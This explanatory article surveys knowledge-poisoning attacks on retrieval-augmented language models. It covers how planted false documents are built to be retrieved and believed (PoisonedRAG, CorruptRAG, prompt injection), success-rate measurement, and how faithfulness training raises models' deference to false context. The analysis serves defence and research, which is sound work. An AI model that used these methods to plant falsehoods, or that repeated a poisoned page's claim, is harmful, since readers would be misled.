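# Poisoned retrieved documents and language models that defer to their context

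## Retrieval, memory and conflicting answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents relevant to a question before answering it. Without them, the model answers from what it learned in training, which stopped at some date and covered some subjects thinly. RAG fills both gaps by fetching text when the question is asked, from an encyclopedia, a company's files or the live web. Search engines that show a written answer above their links work this way, as do many workplace assistants.

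Retrieval also gives outsiders a chance to change the answer if they can put a document where the system will find it. A model that follows its documents closely may then repeat a planted falsehood to the reader.

### From question to answer

A RAG system starts from a collection of documents, usually cut into short passages. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-copied study of these attacks, used a Wikipedia collection of 2,681,468 passages.

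A second component, the retriever, picks the few passages the model will see. It converts the question and every passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. It then scores each passage by how close its embedding is to the question's and keeps the top *k*, often five. Because the score measures only relevance, a false passage about the right subject can score as high as a true one.

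The language model then receives the question and the *k* passages and writes an answer. In the notation of *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), the retriever maps a question *q* and a collection *D* to a small set *D<sub>q</sub>*, and the model produces its answer from the pair (*q*, *D<sub>q</sub>*). The text supplied with the question is the context. What the model could have answered from its trained weights alone is its memory, or "parametric knowledge" in the research papers.

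### When memory and context disagree

Suppose a user asks for the founding year of Brackwater Pumps, an invented manufacturer. The model was trained on a few articles about the firm and answers 1984 when it has no documents. The retriever returns a company history that gives 1991. This is a knowledge conflict, in which the context and the model's memory support different answers. Deference to context is the tendency to give the answer in the context, which here is 1991.

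*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a model's memory and its context from two other kinds. Retrieved documents can contradict one another, and a model's memory can contradict itself, as when the model answers 1984 to one wording of a question and 1986 to another. Real RAG systems often face a mixture of these conflicts because they retrieve several passages at once, and one false passage may appear among four accurate ones.

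Models' answers often conflict with documents that no attacker has tampered with. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared models' unaided answers with the answers in real documents. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, disagreed with the document on 54% of the items in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and on 82% of those in a set built from news articles. The larger Mixtral-8x7B disagreed on 39% and 78%. Question sets of this type use the document's answer as the reference answer, so nearly all of these conflicts came from faulty memory, and following the document was sensible.

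It is less clear whether models follow their memory or the retrieved documents when the two conflict. The review *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites some studies in which models kept to memory and others in which they followed the documents. One of the cited results may explain the difference: models readily accept a coherent context when it is the only evidence supplied, but favour memory when the context contains evidence on both sides. Training and instructions also affect which source models favour, often by design.

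### Four cases

Let the true founding year be 1984. Memory can be right or wrong, and so can the retrieved page.

| Memory | Retrieved page | Always follow the page | Always ignore the page | Best available answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 (right) | 1984 (right) | right | right | 1984 |
| 1984 (right) | 1991 (wrong) | wrong | right | 1984, from memory |
| 1991 (wrong) | 1984 (right) | right | wrong | 1984, from the page |
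| 1991 (wrong) | 1979 (wrong) | wrong | wrong | "I don't know" |

Neither always following the page nor always ignoring it gives the right answer in every case in the table, because sometimes only the model's memory is right and sometimes only the page is. The disagreement alone doesn't show which is right, since in both cases the year in memory differs from the year on the page. A poisoned page exploits this by contradicting a correct memory, because the conflict looks the same as one caused by an outdated memory.

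When neither the model's memory nor the retrieved documents supply the right answer, the best response is to refuse. *RARE* (2025), a test of RAG robustness, defines a robust system as one that answers correctly whatever it retrieves if the model already knows the answer, uses a correct document if the model doesn't, and otherwise declines. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) go further in *Divide-Then-Align*. Their training marks even the correct answer as the wrong response in such cases, on the grounds that it could only be a guess.

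Their data also give an idea of how much a model could gain by knowing when to doubt its passages in ordinary use, when nobody has tampered with them. They sorted test questions by whether Llama 3 8B knew the answer unaided and whether the top three passages contained it. Of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, the model knew the answer to 15.6% and the passages contained it for 64.5%; a model that always picked the right source could reach 67.9%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers models more often remember, the three shares are 43.8%, 58.5% and 73.7%. Compared with always following the passages, perfect judgement would therefore add 3.4 points on Natural Questions and 15.2 on TriviaQA.

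Deferring to the context makes a model much less accurate when that context is misleading. In one test in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), ordinary RAG prompting produced 8.1% correct answers on questions paired with false contexts, compared with 25.8% with no documents.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calculates a limit on a model's accuracy, even if it judges perfectly when to trust its context. Suppose each question comes with a single context, and let *p* be the model's accuracy from memory alone. If the context is false, the model can be right only where its memory is right, so its accuracy cannot exceed *p*. Averaged over equal numbers of true and false contexts, its accuracy cannot exceed (1 + *p*)/2. A model that remembers 60% of the answers can therefore reach at most 80%. A system that retrieves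 several passages can do better if one of them is accurate. The models that Huang and colleagues tested relied too heavily on the supplied text, whether or not it was accurate.

The table also assumes that the user wants the truth about the world. Someone who asks for a summary of the company history wants the summary to give 1991, even if the history is wrong. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same passage could help or harm depending on whether the task called for the context or the model's own knowledge. This is one reason developers build a context-following mode, a setting in which the model should answer from the documents alone.

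### What the attacker wants, can write and cannot see

In knowledge poisoning, an attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, then plants documents so that the system gives that answer to whoever asks. In the Brackwater Pumps example, the false answer might be 1991. Zou and colleagues list more harmful uses, such as a false report of a bankruptcy, bad health information, or a recommendation for one brand over its rivals. Attacks meant to stop a system from answering or to extract private files from it are separate problems with different defences.

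Most studies assume that the attacker can only write text that ends up in the collection. If the collection draws on the open web, the attacker can publish a new website or a fake news story. If it draws on Wikipedia, the attacker may be able to edit an article, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious editing could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An insider can add a file to a company's private collection. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) points to company portals, wikis and community forums that accept users' contributions without strict checks. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), for instance, the attacker adds one document per question and cannot delete or change anyone else's. The study leaves open whether a given real system would allow even these additions.

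Two reported cases from outside the laboratory show that planted content can reach AI answers, though they give little evidence of how often this works. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, although most of the other topics the researchers tried did not catch on. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that an organised group once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to repeat the false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

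The attacker usually has only partial knowledge of the system. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see the collection or access the model, and they test attackers with and without a copy of the retriever. In *POISONCRAFT*, the attacker has the retriever but does not know what users will ask. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set the strictest limits in *PURPOSE*, where the attacker knows only the question and its correct answer and cannot see the retriever, the model or the other retrieved passages.

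Even that attacker can query a public model with comparable general knowledge. The target model's weights are secret, but the attacker can largely guess what it has memorised about well-known facts, because other models have memorised the same things. This matters for every defence that falls back on the model's memory.

### False claims, planted commands and corrupted training

Prompt injection also arrives in retrieved text and is easy to confuse with poisoning. A poisoned page contains a false claim, such as a founding year of 1991, while an injected page contains a command telling the model to answer 1991. A model that ignored every command in retrieved documents could still answer 1991 from the poisoned page, because RAG is meant to supply it with facts from documents.

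In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a filter that looks for suspicious wording, odd formatting and contradictions in retrieved text. It caught every sample that carried a planted instruction and none of those in which the researchers had only swapped a name or a number. A swapped year, for example, leaves no odd wording to find. Each condition had only about 15 poisoned samples, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Some attacks combine a false claim with a command, and a filter for commands may catch those.

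Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants text that a developer will later use to train a model. The falsehood ends up in the model's memory, and deleting the source afterwards does not remove it. Knowledge poisoning does not change the model. It takes effect once the system indexes the document and stops when someone removes the document. Zou and colleagues add that editing a web page is not hard, unlike corrupting the training of a large company's model. The same web page could in principle be retrieved as a document first and used as training text later, and a system that then relied on its memory instead of the document would still be relying on the attacker's claim.

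### Counting successes

Two numbers recur in the experiments. The attack success rate (ASR) measures harm:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer}}{\text{all targeted questions}}$$

Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when its database contains no poisoned documents. In Zou and colleagues' default set-up on Natural Questions, clean accuracy was 70%, and planting five passages per question produced an attack success rate of 97%.

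Readers need the number of refusals as well as the attack success rate (ASR), because a system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero but is useless. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that the usual definition of ASR counts a refusal as a failed attack, and that none of the papers it reviews reports the number of refusals.

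Studies also use different rules for what counts as giving the attacker's answer, so comparing ASRs across papers is risky. The oldest rule is substring matching, which counts an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the output. Zou and colleagues checked this rule by hand and found it slightly too generous in most cases (for GPT-4, 97% by matching and 92% by human reading). But they tested systems without defences. A defended system may well write that the founding year is 1984 and that one unreliable page gives 1991, and substring matching counts this as a successful attack.

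Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how much the scoring method matters. They took saved answers to 100 questions from HotpotQA, which asks for facts that span several documents, and scored them in two ways. Substring matching found the attacker's target in 60 answers both with and without a defence adapted from a system called TrustRAG. When a second language model judged whether each answer endorsed the target, the count was 35 without the defence and 11 with it. Substring matching was also flawed because 17 of the 100 answers contained the target string before any poisoning.

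Matching can also understate an attack's success. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that counts a success only if the correct answer is absent. It misses successful attacks when the false answer contains the true one, as "head and midpiece" contains "midpiece", and it counts a hedged answer as a successful defence. They instead use a model to classify the answers, with a separate label for those that treat both candidates as plausible. In one of their tests, on a system in which several model agents debate the documents, 39% of answers backed only the false claim and another 25% hedged. The ASR is therefore 39% or 64%, depending on whether hedged answers count as successes. Accuracy was 55% because hedged answers also counted as correct.

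Model judges also have problems, and their agreement with human labels varies between studies. Wang and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 293 of 300 outputs. Dahal and Xiong's judge, which could also return "uncertain", agreed with human readers about endorsement on 64 of 95 outputs, or 64 of 69 excluding the uncertain verdicts. A judge also still needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) uses a judge but counts even a mention of the attacker's answer as a success.

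Studies also differ in which cases they count when calculating ASR. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) counts only cases where the retriever returned the poisoned document, so its rate excludes attacks that failed at retrieval. Wang and colleagues report ASR both ways. They tested their attack on MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries, against a system that checks whether retrieved claims are consistent with the model's memory. The average ASR was 91.5% when the poisoned document was retrieved and about 69% over all questions.

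## How models are made to follow their context

When a document conflicts with a model's training data, developers usually want the model to follow the document, because training data goes out of date and many users ask about a particular file. Unless they are specially trained to do this, models often rely on what they learned earlier.

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Faithfulness-QA* that standard training gives a model no signal to favour its context, because the training objective treats every word alike, whether it comes from the context or from memorised facts. An instruction in the prompt can supply that signal, and so can extra steps when the model answers a question, such as FaithfulRAG's comparison of a document's facts with the model's memory. Training a model to favour its context builds the preference into its weights, so that it works without a special prompt.

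### Training on false documents

Later work often uses the method of Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, as a baseline. It trains models on documents that are wrong on purpose. When a document and the model's memory agree, an answer could come from either, so only a conflict shows which one the model used. The method has five steps:

1. Take true facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). Bi and colleagues started from heavily visited Wikipedia pages, because models remember popular facts well, and collected 30,295 facts.
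2. Replace the object with a false one of the same type. Moore, an English footballer, becomes a citizen of the United States.
3. Write a context around the false fact. GPT-4 first describes Moore with the true fact included, and a substitution then puts the false country in its place throughout. The writing comes before the swap so that the text doesn't leave out the falsehood or contradict it.
4. Write two answers, each with a short chain of reasoning. The one that follows the false context gets the label "faithful", and the one that gives the true answer gets the label "stubborn".
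5. Train the model to prefer the faithful answer to the stubborn one.

The same procedure produced ConFiQA, a test with 6,000 questions in each of three parts. The first part has single-hop questions, which need one fact. The other two have questions that need a chain of facts. In one of them a single fact in the chain is false, and in the other all of them are. One of the chained questions asks for the head of state of Moore's country. In its context, Moore is American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is the American president. A model that follows the context will answer Komšić instead of Charles III, the answer it learned in training.

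For the last step Bi and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. It minimises this loss, averaged over the training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_f) - \log r(y_s)]\big), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the context with the question, *y<sub>f</sub>* is the faithful answer and *y<sub>s</sub>* is the stubborn one. The ratio *r*(*y*) is an answer's probability under the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, divided by its probability under the reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, a fixed copy of the model from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from the reference.

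At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Now suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the faithful answer 4 times as likely as under the reference model and the stubborn answer a quarter as likely. The logarithms are 1.386 and −1.386, which differ by 2.773. Multiplying by β gives 0.277, σ(0.277) is 0.569, and the loss falls to about 0.564.

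The loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms, so making the faithful answer 16 times more likely and leaving the stubborn one unchanged would give the same loss. To reduce the loss to 0.1, the two changes together would have to shift the odds by a factor of about six billion. Small changes at each token (a word or piece of a word) can produce a shift that large, because the probability of a written answer is a product over all its tokens, and a doubling at each of 33 tokens is enough.

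### Results on ConFiQA

The main measure is the percentage of answers that give the false context's answer without negating it or also giving the true one. These are the scores on single-hop questions:

| Model | Untrained | With a special prompt | Fine-tuned on faithful answers only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
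| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. Training a model on faithful answers alone hardly changed it. In these experiments, models became more faithful to their context only when the training also marked the true answer as the worse one.

The training left the models' knowledge largely intact. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that supplies no documents, changed by at most 2.2 points. A model trained this way can still produce the true answer without a document, but it more often gives the document's answer when one is supplied.

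Among the untrained models, the newer and larger ones followed false contexts less. Llama-2-13B scored 55.3, below the smaller Llama-2 model, and GPT-4o scored 12.1. Bi and colleagues suggested that better-trained models are more confident in their stored knowledge, but wanted more experiments before relying on the trend.

Later measurements make the trend look less regular. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) measured how often models' answers to the single-hop questions exactly matched the context's answer. Without Context-DPO, Qwen3-8B, from 2025, scored 64.2 and the older Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0. Context-DPO raised the Llama model to 76.7 but left the Qwen model at 63.9, so the method doesn't work on every model either. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found the opposite trend with other kinds of context, as larger Qwen3 base models resisted misleading context less than smaller ones.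 Most of that effect came from misleading worked examples in the prompt, which differ from retrieved pages.

### Reinforcement learning and FaithEval

A second approach lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 synthetic questions for this in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, again from Wikidata facts, and used GPT-4o to write the contexts. Some contexts state the answer plainly, some require several steps of reasoning, and some mix the relevant passage with passages about other questions. A fourth, counterfactual kind contradicts a known fact, and the false answer given in the text counts as correct.

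For each question, the model writes a group of responses, each with a long answer and a short one. A response can earn three rewards of one point each. It earns the first if its short answer exactly matches the expected one, and the second if the model can reach the expected short answer when the training program replaces the context with the long answer. It earns the third for keeping to the required format. Training then makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

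Suppose the model reads a page that gives Brackwater Pumps' founding year as 1991, then writes four answers, one saying 1991 and three saying 1984. Counting only the first reward, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The 1991 answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each 1984 answer gets −0.58. Training then makes the model give 1991 more often, and the calculation never uses the firm's real founding year.

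Much of the improvement came from ordinary documents. Averaged over the short-answer tests, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 73.1% with the full method. When Si and colleagues replaced the counterfactual contexts with factual ones, accuracy still reached 67.8%. Some of those tests use accurate documents, so part of the gain is simply better reading. Accuracy also rose in normal use, from 44.8% to 51.7% on four sets of questions with real, noisy retrieved passages.

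One of the tests, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), was designed to measure whether a model's answers match the supplied text. Its counterfactual part starts from about 1,000 multiple-choice questions in school science. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option. One question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the invented passage describes an overlooked magnetism in wood that early shipbuilders used. The prompt tells the model to use only the context, and the test counts "wood is magnetic" as correct.

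GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these school science questions correctly with no passage. When given a fabricated article supporting an invented answer, it gave that answer 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues consider that rate too low, since people could easily find the expected answer in the text. For someone worried about planted documents, the result shows that a single fabricated article can lead the model to give a false answer on nearly half the questions.

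The other two parts of FaithEval are less one-sided. In one, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In the other, two documents disagree and the model should reply "conflict". The GPT-4 models did so in about 89% of cases and the small Phi-3 models in about 6%. A model with a perfect score on FaithEval would therefore report a disagreement between documents, but repeat a falsehood whenever nothing in the context contradicted it.

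Si and colleagues' training raised Llama-3-8B's score on the counterfactual part of FaithEval from 52.0% to 74.6%. Their version of Context-DPO raised the same model's accuracy on ConFiQA from 58.2% to 72.9% but lowered it on FaithEval from 52.0% to 37.5%. Training a model to follow one type of false document doesn't necessarily make it follow another, and a single deference score can hide the difference.

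### Deference from accurate documents

Falsehoods in the training data are not necessary for deference. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, studied the ordinary stage of training in which a model learns to respond to requests. They trained two versions of each of three base models on 29,000 examples, one with relevant passages attached and one without. They then gave the models questions with altered passages that supported false answers. The versions trained with passages gave the altered answer more often:

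| Base model | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

This training used the usual next-word objective, so Ju and colleagues go too far when they argue that only an explicit signal can steer a model towards its context. The training also helps to explain an apparently contrary result, cited in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), in which the same stage of training made models rely less on their context when it conflicted with what they had already learned. Lee and colleagues point out that the data in such research had no documents attached.

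At each step of writing an answer, a model gives every earlier token a numerical weight, called attention. In the version trained without passages, the context received the most attention at 23.6% of the steps, and the answer written so far did at 51.1%. In the version trained with passages, the context received the most attention at 60.6% of the steps. That version did worse on questions without documents, which it had to answer from memory.

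An even mix of the two kinds of training data gave the best balance in a single model. Using two separate models did slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6. Questions that came with a document went to the model trained with documents. This rule makes sense if the supplied context is reliable, as Lee and colleagues assume. But on a system where outsiders can add documents, it sends every question with a poisoned page to the more deferential model.

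Other recent work tries to teach models when to rely on the context. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave each question two contexts, one sufficient to answer it and one with the key information removed or blurred. A faithful model should answer from the first and say "I don't know" to the second. Of the 39 models tested, 35 were much more prone to answering without enough evidence than to refusing when they had it. This was partly because models sometimes gave the right answer from memory when the context no longer contained it, which Zhang and colleagues call "leakage" and count as an error.

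One training method rewards a model according to whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. If it is insufficient, the model gets +1 for abstaining and −1 for any answer. If it is sufficient, the model gets +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining. Training worked best with equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient contexts. When trained only on sufficient contexts, both Llama models learned to answer every question, whatever the passage contained.

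A model trained this way learns to be careful about missing evidence, but the results suggest it becomes less careful about false evidence. The training passages came from Wikipedia-based question sets and contained no invented facts. After training, Llama-3.1-8B gave the context's answer in 47.0% of cases where the context contained false facts, up from 29.6%. On the matching true contexts, its score rose by only 1.4 points. The effect was small in two Qwen3 models, with rises of 1.5 and 3.8 points. A poisoned page that plainly states the attacker's answer is a sufficient context, so this reward favours repeating that answer.

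Recent open models still resist some false contexts without special training. When Zhang and colleagues told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from the context, it gave the expected answer for 85.5% of true contexts and 42.1% of false ones. For Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on, the figures were 89.6% and 54.2%.

### A training example beside a poisoned page

Suppose again that Brackwater Pumps was founded in 1984 and that the model remembers this correctly. A Context-DPO training example about the firm and an attack on it would look like this:

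| | Training example | Poisoned page |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When was Brackwater Pumps founded? | When was Brackwater Pumps founded? |
| Year in the model's memory | 1984 | 1984 |
| Year in the document | 1991 | 1991 |
| Who put the false year there | A researcher | An attacker |
| Answer that person wants | 1991 | 1991 |

The two documents differ only in who wrote them, but the loss has no term for who wrote a text or whether it is true. Its input *x* contains the text of the context and the question, so if the two documents have the same wording, the trained model must treat them identically. Si and colleagues' rewards and the two kinds of training from 2026 also leave out authorship and truth.

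Training a model to follow its context can make it defer to convincing false text. Si and colleagues' training raised the score on FaithEval's fluent, multi-paragraph fabrications. Some false documents used in training are much cruder. Ju and colleagues made their 99,094 training examples by swapping names automatically, which took about five and a half hours on one ordinary processor. In one example, the actor David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois". A model could conceivably learn to follow such clumsy edits and remain wary of a well-written lie.

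The choice of facts makes the training even more like an attack. *When to Trust Context* (2025) gave models without special training increasingly distorted versions of the right answer. Models soon rejected the context as the distortion grew if they knew the fact well, but if they knew it poorly or not at all, they followed the context more than 70% of the time, even at the largest distortions. Models therefore start with some resistance to false context, mostly on facts they know well. Bi and colleagues chose popular facts because models remember them well, so Context-DPO trains against this resistance where it is most useful.

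Accurate documents that correct a model's memory are plentiful, because the memory is usually wrong when it conflicts with an untampered document. But training only on these documents may not stop a model from following false ones. Lee and colleagues' models and Zhang and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B became more willing to follow false passages after training on ordinary ones. Accurate training documents teach a model that documents are worth following, but give it no practice in noticing false ones.

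A real system may retrieve accurate passages alongside the poisoned one, but ConFiQA and the counterfactual part of FaithEval supply no evidence for the true answer. They test the model as if the attacker had written everything it reads on the point. How much deference raises the success of attacks on whole systems therefore has to be measured separately.

### Does the user's instruction settle it?

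Defenders of this kind of training can reply that the user gives the context its authority. Someone who asks what a file states has decided that the answer should come from the file, so a model that answers from memory fails to follow the request. FaithEval's prompt explicitly calls for the context's answer, so "wood is magnetic" is what the questioner requested.

The reply is right when the user has chosen the document and asks what it says, for example when they want a summary of the Brackwater company history. If the user is an editor checking that history for mistakes, an assistant that silently supplied 1984 would hide the error.

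Instructions also strongly affect what models do. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on 959 questions, with and without an instruction to stay within the context. When passages suggested a wrong answer without strictly supporting it, the instruction cut wrong answers from 29.3% to 15.1% and raised abstentions from 12.2% to 77.9%, but correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% because the models could no longer draw on what they had learned in training. The instruction gives no such protection when a passage states a falsehood outright, because a model that follows it perfectly will give the false answer.

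The argument from authority is much weaker for search engines and workplace assistants. The person who asks when Brackwater Pumps was founded wants to know about the firm and may never see the page. Any instruction to rely on the documents comes from the developer, who wrote it before the poisoned page existed. The developer was trusting the collection as a whole, so an attacker who can add a page benefits from that trust even though no one agreed to extend it to that page.

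The training also does not tie deference to an instruction, since Context-DPO raised the ConFiQA scores without changing the prompt. It also made models more likely to follow facts that users state themselves. On questions where the prompt supplied a replacement fact and one worked example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 71.3%. Bi and colleagues present this as a further benefit, which it is when the user is cooperative. But if the user's authority justifies deference, a model has to distinguish the user's words from those of a retrieved page, and this training made models more likely to follow both.

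A model could satisfy the user and still warn the reader by attributing the claim, as in "The company history gives 1991, though other accounts give 1984." Bi and colleagues' main measure does not count that answer as faithful, because it also mentions the true year, 1984. Si and colleagues' first reward requires a short answer that exactly matches the expected one, so it rewards "1991" but not "1991, according to the company history".

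## How a poisoned document captures the answer

The tests in the last section put a false document directly into the model's context. An attacker must first get a retriever to select the document as one of about five passages from a collection that may hold millions. The model must then base its answer on that document rather than on the other passages or what it learned in training. Zou and colleagues stated these two requirements as formal conditions, which later attacks are also designed to meet.

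### The two conditions

Suppose the attacker has *M* target questions, *Q*<sub>1</sub> to *Q<sub>M</sub>*, and has chosen a false answer *R<sub>i</sub>* to each. The attacker wants the set of planted documents, Γ, that solves

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\text{LLM}(Q_i,\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\ D\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big)$$

Here *D* is the original collection, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of *k* passages that the retriever picks for *Q<sub>i</sub>* from *D* plus the planted documents. The function $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the quantity to maximise is the attack success rate.

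Standard optimization methods do not work well here because they improve a text by following small changes in the result, but picking the top *k* passages and picking each word of an answer are all-or-nothing steps. The attacker also cannot see the collection or the model's weights. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced the problem with two conditions for each planted document. The retriever should pick the document for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model should give the attacker's answer when the document is its only context (the generation condition).

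The generation condition is a simplification because it considers a planted document alone, when the model usually receives it with others. Zou and colleagues reason that a document that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. The condition is also very close to what ConFiQA's single-hop questions and the counterfactual part of FaithEval measure. The higher a model scores on those tests, the easier it is for an attacker to meet the condition.

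A text written to meet one condition may fail the other. A document that only repeats the question will rank near the top of the search results but contains no false claim, while a persuasive false article may be worded too differently from the question to rank high enough. Zou and colleagues' attack, PoisonedRAG, joins two pieces of text, one for each condition. A language model writes the false claim, and the attacker checks that a model reading it gives the false answer, trying again if it doesn't. This took 1.2 to 2.7 queries per document on average.

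The text an attacker adds to get the document retrieved depends on what the attacker knows. Without access to the retriever, the attacker can use the question itself, since no text is closer to it. With a copy of the retriever, the attacker can search for words that raise the document's similarity score, though the result may contain strings of odd words. Keeping the retriever secret is a weak defence, because access made little difference. On Natural Questions, planted documents filled 96% of the retrieved places without access and 100% with it, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time in both cases.

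Zou and colleagues also tested each piece alone, planting five documents per question and retrieving five passages:

| Planted text | Places filled, Natural Questions | ASR | Places filled, HotpotQA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval piece only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| False claim only | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Both | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Text that only matched the question almost never changed the answer. On HotpotQA, the false claim alone was enough to change it, probably because the questions name specific people and works that any relevant passage would also name.

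### The original results

The PoisonedRAG attack, run without access to the retriever, succeeded on 88% to 99% of target questions across three question sets and eight models. The collections held 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. In a further test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions items. Collection size offers little protection because a planted document competes only with the few passages closest to the question.

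The attack was also narrow. On 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned planted passages 0.3% of the time, and they changed none of the answers. An operator who monitored only average accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

These results are an early baseline, obtained under conditions that favored the attacker. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the prompt instructed them to rely on the supplied passages and to say they did not know if the answer was not there. The attacker also planted as many documents as the system retrieved, so the model often received only planted documents. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead of five, so that accurate or irrelevant passages outnumbered planted ones by about nine to one, the rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%.

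Poisoning sometimes fails. In one case, GPT-4 received both an accurate passage about a Christmas carol and a planted one, and it named the right author. In another, the planted passage mentioned a chemical's true name before giving the false one, and GPT-3.5 picked the true name. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the model's memory.

### What a reliance control can change

For a single planted document, the attack success rate is roughly a product:

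$$\text{ASR} \approx r \times s$$

Here *r* is the share of target questions for which the retriever returns the document, and *s* is the share of those for which the model then gives the attacker's answer. The product leaves out the rare cases where a model gives the false answer without seeing the document.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared several attacks with one planted document per question. They reported *r* and the ASR, and dividing one by the other gives *s*. These are the figures for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions with five retrieved passages:

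| Planted document | *r* | ASR | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tuned only to match the question | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 99% | 69% | 70% |
| Prompt injection | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded | 98% | 95% | 97% |

The retriever picked nearly all of these documents, so the attacks differ almost entirely in *s*, the part that depends on deference. A reliance control acts on *s*. If one made the model reject half of the planted claims it now accepts, *s* for CorruptRAG's template would fall from 0.99 to about 0.5, and the ASR would fall to 0.98 × 0.5, or 49%. The model would still receive the poisoned page on 98% of the target questions.

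A defence aimed at the retriever instead blocks some poisoned documents and leaves the model about as likely to follow the rest. When Zhang and colleagues reworded users' questions before the search, the retriever picked PoisonedRAG's documents 91% of the time instead of 99%. If *s* had stayed at 0.70, the ASR would have fallen to about 63%, close to the 65% they measured.

In principle, a reliance control could reduce *s* almost to zero, even with a poisoned page in every context, by making the model ignore its documents entirely. But the model would then have to answer from memory, which often lacks the answer, as the data from Sun, Xie and colleagues showed.

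The other retrieved passages also affect *s*. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five passages were planted and measured the ASR each time:

| Planted passages out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

With five planted passages, only the model's memory could contradict the attacker, and the attack almost always succeeded. With one planted passage, the attack failed about half the time, so most of the resistance came from the other passages. Any control that shifts weight from the context as a whole to the model's memory therefore reduces the influence of the accurate passages as well as the false one. Two later attacks, PURPOSE and DenialRAG, target systems that do consult the model's memory.

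The table also shows why planting several documents helps an attacker. In the earlier test of PoisonedRAG's separate pieces, the false claims alone filled half as many places as the complete documents on Natural Questions, but the ASR fell by less than a third, from 97% to 69%, so one or two planted passages are often enough.

### Attacks with one document

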